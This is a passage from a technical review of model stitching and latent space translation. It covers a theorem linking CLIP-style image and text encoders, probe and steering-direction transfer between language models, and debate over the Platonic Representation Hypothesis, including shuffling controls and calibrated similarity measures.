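Let f and g be the image and text encoders of one model, and f̃ and g̃ those of another. All their vectors have length one, and for simplicity both spaces have d dimensions. The theorem has three premises:

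- The two models agree on how well images and texts match. That is, f(x)·g(y) = f̃(x)·g̃(y) for every image x with each of d anchor texts, and for every text y with each of d anchor images.
- The vectors of the anchor texts in the second model, and of the anchor images in the first, are linearly independent, so they span the space.
- The images are varied enough that no stretching of the space could leave all their lengths unchanged.

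The proof begins with the anchor texts. Put their vectors into the columns of two matrices, G for the first model and G̃ for the second. The first premise then says that Gᵀf(x) = G̃ᵀf̃(x). Since G̃ is invertible,

f̃(x) = A f(x), with A = (G̃ᵀ)⁻¹Gᵀ.

The matrix A is the same for every image, so a linear map connects the two image encoders. Substituting it into the agreement for the anchor images gives

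f(x)·g(y) = A f(x)·g̃(y) = f(x)·Aᵀg̃(y).

This holds for d independent vectors f(x), so g(y) = Aᵀg̃(y), or g̃(y) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹g(y). The map for text is therefore the inverse transpose of A. If A doubles lengths along a direction, the map for text must halve them. A linear map fitted on images and applied unchanged to text doubles them, which is one reason looser maps can fail on text.

The last step of the proof uses the fact that f(x) and A f(x) both have length one. If the images are varied enough, this forces A to be orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix equals its own inverse transpose, so images and text share one map.

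A two-dimensional case shows why variety matters. If the only image vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a matrix can send them to unit vectors 60 degrees apart, which preserves both lengths but is not a rotation. Adding a third vector, (0.6, 0.8), rules this out, because its length stays at one only if the other two remain at right angles.

The third premise requires at least d(d + 1)/2 images in d dimensions. That is 3 in the plane but 131,328 in the 512 dimensions of the smaller CLIP models. The pet collection has only about 7,000 photos, so the exact theorem doesn't cover the experiment it accompanies. Gupta and colleagues also prove results for models that agree only approximately and for images that occupy fewer dimensions, although the result for fewer dimensions takes the rotation between the image encoders as given.

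The first premise also needs justification, because two models may disagree on how well an image and a text match. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the optimal score for an image and a text under this kind of training is the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than they would by chance, plus a constant. If two models were trained on differently filtered samples of the same population of image-text pairs, their scores would then differ only by a constant, provided the filters were applied to images and texts separately.

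LAION-400M does not meet that condition because its creators selected images and captions together, using CLIP to discard pairs that matched poorly. The two CLIP models in the first comparison are therefore not fully independent, since one was used to filter the other's training data. The comparisons with SigLIP and FLAVA do not involve LAION-400M.

### Between large language models

Each layer of a large language model produces a vector for every word or word fragment, and later layers compute with these vectors. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used an affine map to join the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. Each pair had a smaller and a larger model from the same family, trained on the same data. The researchers measured the loss on predicting the next word fragment (lower is better).

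GPT-2 Small has a loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 Medium has a loss of 2.77. Feeding the small model's vectors into the medium one gave a loss of 3.08, about as good as the small model alone. The result was worse for Gemma 2. The models with 2 and 9 billion parameters have losses of 2.52 and 2.36, but the stitched model had a loss of 3.28. It typically gives the correct next token a probability about 2.5 times lower than the larger model does.

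The maps were also useful outside stitched models. Chen and colleagues transferred a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's vectors into more interpretable features, from a small Pythia model to a larger one. The transferred autoencoder worked poorly at first, but using it as a starting point reduced the computing needed to train a good one by 30–50%.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted affine maps between the middle layers of models from different families, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 passages of neutral text, then used them to transfer single directions for truthfulness and for positive sentiment between models. A direction can serve as a probe, which detects a concept from a vector's dot product with the direction. Adding the direction to a model's vectors can also steer the model's output.

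Steering directions and probes need different translations, for the same reason that images and text did in the theorem. A steering direction is a displacement, so the matrix M that maps model A's vectors to model B's can translate it. A probe w scores a vector h of model A as w·h. Applying the probe to a vector h′ of model B requires first mapping h′ back to A's space with the reverse matrix N. The score is then w·(Nh′) = (Nᵀw)·h′, apart from a constant, so the probe in B's space is Nᵀw.

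Translating a probe the wrong way can make it nearly useless. The researchers measured how often a probe ranked a true answer above a false one, and compared its margin over chance with that of the target model's own probe. A truthfulness probe moved from LLaMA to Gemma had 89% of the margin of Gemma's own probe when translated correctly, but only 10% when translated as if it were a steering direction.

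Across both concepts and all six ordered pairs of models, correctly translated probes kept 81–91% of the margin. Steering directions kept 44–93% of the effect of the target's own direction, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 cases. The two percentages measure different things. The target's own probes were also so close to perfect that a weaker probe loses little on the probe scale. On a scale that corrects for this, probes kept 65–79% and still did better than steering directions in nine cases. Sadeghi and Becker describe the difference only as a tendency, because nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds they had fixed in advance.

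For truthfulness probes, an orthogonal map kept 80–93% of the margin, about the same as the affine maps. This result extends the 2023 finding on classifiers to much larger models from different families, though only for single directions.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that, under some technical conditions, an invertible affine map connects the internal vectors of two language models that behave identically. LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma don't behave identically, and the maps between them were far from exact. The maps predicted 48–70% of the variation in the target model's vectors on new neutral text, but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The probes still kept most of their accuracy, because a probe needs the map to preserve only one direction. The poor fit may have hurt steering more than probing, so part of the loss in steering could be due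 to the maps rather than to a real difference between the models.

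## Does successful stitching show that representations converge?

Stitching is useful whatever the reason it works. Many researchers also treat it as evidence that separately trained networks come to represent data in the same way. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- The two networks learned independently of each other.
- A simple map, fitted on a few hundred or a few thousand pairs, also works on data outside the fit.
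- Such a simple map could not have produced the agreement by itself.
- Therefore the two representations already agreed before anyone fitted the map.

Maiorca gives a reason to expect such agreement. Two image classifiers may differ in architecture, size and starting weights, but both must learn to place cats closer to dogs than to vehicles, tell breeds apart, and ignore lighting and pose. These shared requirements could give both spaces a similar shape, though this is hard to see because their coordinates differ.

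### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Stitching results are often used to support the wider claim that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photos and sentences are the shadows, and a sufficiently capable model recovers the reality behind them. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, because larger models are more likely to find the best one, and because training favours simple solutions.

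They also show how convergence would work in an idealised world, where every event has one photo and one sentence and neither loses any information. Some training methods, including CLIP's, tie the dot product of two vectors to how much more often than chance the two observations occur together, apart from a constant. Photos and sentences of the same events occur together equally often. So for an image encoder f, a text encoder g and any two events a and b,

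f(xₐ)·f(x_b) = g(yₐ)·g(y_b) + c,

where c is a constant. Centring both sets of vectors removes c, and two sets of vectors with the same dot products differ only by an orthogonal map. In this idealised world, Procrustes analysis would therefore translate perfectly.

Using stitching as evidence of convergence requires the reverse, that successful translation implies similar representations. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) derives bounds under weaker assumptions, but these also infer stitching performance from similarity. They limit how much performance a stitched model can lose, given how closely the two networks' pairwise similarities match. A stitched model could still do well when the similarities match poorly.

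The hypothesis also predicts that models become more alike as they become more capable, which translation between models of one size can't show. Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on a broad set of tasks represented images more similarly than those that did badly. To compare vision models with language models, they used images and captions from Wikipedia. They found each item's nearest neighbours among the images and among the captions, and measured the overlap. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this indicated strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

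In one stitching experiment, Csiszárik and colleagues widened a convolutional network in steps and found that stitched accuracy rose with width. But they trained the stitching layer through the decoder, and that layer has more parameters in a wider network, so the networks themselves may not have become more alike.

### Shared training data

Networks trained separately usually share some training data. Maiorca and colleagues trained their paired autoencoders on the same images. Among their text encoders, BERT, ELECTRA and ALBERT learned from English Wikipedia and the same collection of books, and RoBERTa's larger training set includes both. Maiorca and colleagues' explanation also assumes this overlap, since it starts from two models with the same data and objective.

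The agreement is still real, but because the training data overlap, both networks may have learned the structure of one dataset, including its quirks, rather than the structure of the world. Testing encoders trained on data that don't overlap would help distinguish these explanations. Lenc and Vedaldi came close to this test when they stitched object and scene classifiers together, but the task changed along with the data, so either change could explain the poor results in deeper layers.

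Translation between text and images is better evidence of convergence, because an article and a photo have little in common as raw data. But people choose what to write about and photograph, and their choices overlap. Huh and colleagues also mention that researchers prefer models that behave in human-like ways and run well on existing hardware. These preferences could make models similar even if other good representations exist.

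The test data matter too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that representations depend on both the trained model and the inputs, so the models alone are unlikely to explain all of the alignment. If the inputs fall into a few obvious groups, any two competent encoders will produce similar representations.

### Maps that create agreement

Whether the map itself could have produced the agreement depends on how it was fitted. Latent space translation uses direct matching rather than task loss matching, which trains the map through the decoder.

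Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that task loss matching can create a lot of agreement. They drew ten random vectors, one for each digit, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. They trained a linear stitching layer to feed these copies into a digit classifier. The classifier sorted them at least as accurately as it had sorted real digits, although they did not come from images. In another test, they stitched a digit classifier to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. The stitching still worked, especially at the later layers.

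Linear algebra explains much of this. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, ten random vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so a matrix can map them to any ten points. The labels determine which points the decoder needs. Smith and colleagues attribute their results largely to well-separated clusters, and accuracy fell when they added enough noise to blur the clusters.

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) ran a simpler check. They trained ten convolutional networks and ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10, stitched together layers within each network, and recorded which layer each one matched best. Every layer should match itself best. All of them did under direct matching, but only 64% of layers in the convolutional networks and 24% in the transformers did under task loss matching.

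Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the trained maps produced vectors unlike those the decoder normally receives, and that these happened to trigger the right label. They trained detectors to recognise abnormal vectors, and in most cases these detectors completely separated the output of task loss matching from genuine vectors. When direct matching gave good accuracy, the same detectors classified its output as normal. Even so, stitching by direct matching identified the corresponding layer in separately trained transformers only 12% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing among the 12 layers.

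These failures of task loss matching don't apply to the 2023 results. Maiorca and colleagues fitted their maps to the anchors alone, so weaknesses in the decoder could not affect the fit. But direct matching can also be misleading if the researcher can choose the pairs. Smith and colleagues took one autoencoder trained on pictures of clothing and another on handwritten digits. They paired clothing vectors with digit vectors to keep the total distance small, then trained a map on those pairs. The stitched autoencoder turned pictures of clothing into pictures that looked like digits.

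In latent space translation, the pairs are fixed in advance because both vectors in a pair come from the same image or article. Each new input therefore has one correct translation, and a stitched autoencoder should be judged on whether it reproduces the image it received, not just on whether it produces a plausible digit.

Direct matching may also underestimate similarity, because it gives no extra weight to the directions that the later layers use. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) proposed a test of whether two networks rely on the same information. Starting from random noise, they adjust an image until the first network gives it almost the same vector as a real photo. They fit the map on these artificial images and evaluate it on real ones. For example, if the first network detects only colour, the artificial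 image needs to match only the photo's colour. A second network that detects shape will respond to the two images differently, so the map learns the wrong correspondence and does badly on real photos. In their experiments, this test found differences that ordinary stitching had missed.

### Is the true relation a rotation?

The success of orthogonal maps does not by itself show that the encoders' spaces differ mostly by a rotation. Orthogonal maps could also outperform least-squares maps because they overfit less. Suppose the true map between two spaces stretches some directions by 10% and shrinks the others by 10%. The best rotation is then off by 10% in every direction, but it can still beat a least-squares map that has larger errors because of noise in the anchors.

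More anchors would help distinguish between these explanations, because the least-squares matrix approaches the best linear map as the number of anchors grows. With enough anchors, the linear map will only match the orthogonal one if the spaces differ by a rotation, but will perform better if they differ by more than a rotation.

### Ten classes can always be matched

A rotation can give excellent accuracy even when two encoders share very little. Suppose each encoder sends ten classes of images to ten tight clusters, with all the cluster centres equally far from one another. Centre the ten points and scale them to length one. The centres m₁ to m₁₀ then satisfy

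mᵢ·mⱼ = −1/9 for every i ≠ j,

and the other encoder's centres satisfy the same equation. Since the dot products are equal, some orthogonal map sends every centre in the first space to its partner in the second. There is such a map for each of the 3,628,800 ways of pairing ten centres with ten centres, including one that sends cats to lorries and lorries to cats.

Now suppose the encoders arrange the images within each class in unrelated ways. For example, one arranges its cat pictures by breed and the other by background. The rotation that matches the class centres still gives nearly perfect ten-way accuracy, because the clusters are tight, but a breed classifier would fail on the translated vectors. The ten centres span only nine directions, so in a 768-dimensional space the other 759 could be unrelated without affecting that accuracy.

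Procrustes analysis can find this rotation from the anchors without any labels, because each anchor pairs an image with itself, so cats are always paired with cats. Equally spaced classes are also realistic, since classifiers trained long enough tend toward this arrangement in their last layer. The encoders in the 2023 experiments had not been trained to classify CIFAR-10, so their clusters were probably less regular, but a ten-way classification score can't show how much else the encoders shared.

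Successful stitching is stronger evidence of convergence when the labels are finer, because a linear classifier for k classes depends on at most k − 1 directions. That is one direction for the film reviews in IMDB, nine for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100. Reconstruction can test all 500 coordinates of an autoencoder's latent vector. The text results of Gupta and colleagues are also strong evidence, because the rotation was fitted only on images and could not adapt to text.

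### Shuffling the anchors

Researchers can test how much the pairing contributes by shuffling one set of anchor vectors, so that almost every vector has the wrong partner. They then fit the map as before, test the stitched model on the same unseen data, and repeat with many shuffles. Everything except the pairing stays the same, including the number of anchors, the decoder and the flexibility of the map. If the shuffled maps score well, the original score is weak evidence of shared structure.

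The main tables in Maiorca and colleagues' paper include a baseline showing that stitching fails without translation, but no control showing how well a map fitted on shuffled pairs would do.

Shuffling all the anchor pairs would probably reduce accuracy to roughly chance, because the anchors would no longer show which clusters correspond. Shuffling within classes is more informative. Each cat picture is paired with a different cat picture, so the anchors keep only the class information. In the example with ten equally spaced centres, accuracy would hardly change. If the same happened with real encoders on CIFAR-10, their high score would be evidence of little more than shared classes. For autoencoders, the stitched model might still produce the right digit, but in the wrong handwriting. The gap between the scores for the true pairing and the within-class shuffle would measure how much the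 two spaces share beyond their classes.

### Shared neighbours or shared distances

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used shuffling to test the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported. They identified two reasons larger models can appear more similar by chance. The first is that they are wider. If two unrelated representations have d₁ and d₂ standardised, uncorrelated coordinates, their squared sample covariances over n examples add up to d₁d₂/(n − 1) on average, which grows with width. The second is that they are deeper. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so having more layers gives more chances of a high score by luck.

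To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which image and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. From the shuffled scores they took a threshold c that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. A raw score s, on a scale with a maximum of 1, then becomes

(s − c) / (1 − c),

or zero if s is below c.

The study tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of items. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For the distance that remains after a Procrustes fit, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For shared nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85.

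Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but find little evidence that their global geometry converges. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and consider it a refinement of the Platonic one. Correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are well above zero, so some global trend may remain.

In their analysis, where each item's ten neighbours are chosen from 1,023 others, two unrelated representations would share about 1% of neighbours. The score of 0.16 is far above that, but it still means that more than eight in ten neighbours differ.

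*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that comparing nearest-neighbour counts with CKA changes two things at once. Counting shared nearest neighbours is a local measure that ignores exact distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It finds each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items, and counts the links that two models share. All 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than chance would predict, and more capable models generally shared more. The paper concludes that shared structure extends to the global scale.

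However, the spanning tree is less global than this suggests. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This helps explain why the new measure had a correlation of 0.97 with shared neighbours, and it weakens the evidence for shared global structure.

You and colleagues then added distances to both measures. After putting the two spaces on a common scale, they gave each shared link a weight that depended on how closely the models agreed on its length. If one length is r times the other, with r at least 1, the weight is

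r^(−1/τ),

where a smaller τ makes the test stricter. For a 10% difference in length, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. At these three settings, the neighbour score kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the tree score kept 83%, 35% and 6%.

A stricter test lowers the scores by design. Their rise with capability also flattened, both for neighbours and for the tree, which is more informative. The figures are roughly what one would expect if the lengths of shared links differed by 15–20% on average. That is a large error for anyone who needs exact geometry, but many decoders can tolerate it.

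### Why translation can still work

A classifier will label a translated vector correctly as long as the vector lands on the right side of its boundaries. Suppose two class centres are 10 units apart, with the boundary halfway between them. A vector 1 unit from its own centre can move almost 4 units in any direction and keep its label. Translation can therefore preserve nearly all of a classifier's accuracy while distorting many of the distances between vectors.

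The map can also correct some of the differences that lower two models' similarity scores. If one space is a stretched copy of another, their distances differ, but an affine map can translate between the spaces perfectly.

The inflation that Gröger and colleagues found in the Procrustes distance matters less for translation. They measured that distance on the same items used to fit the rotation, and some of their models had up to eight times as many dimensions as items. With so many dimensions, a rotation can bring even unrelated points closer together. Stitching experiments test the map on new data, where these accidental matches don't help.

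The studies also compare different things. Gröger et al. and You et al. examined how similarity between vision and language models changes with capability. Most of the high stitching scores come from pairs of image encoders or pairs of text encoders, which could be very similar without growing more similar as models become more capable. The closest counterpart to the vision-language comparisons is the news experiment, which depended mainly on matching topics, the kind of agreement that remained after calibration.

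If neighbourhoods converge but distances do not, larger encoders should do better in the news experiment, while the distance between each translated vector and its exact target should shrink much less. Repeating the experiment with encoders of increasing size, and with shuffled anchors at each size, would test this.
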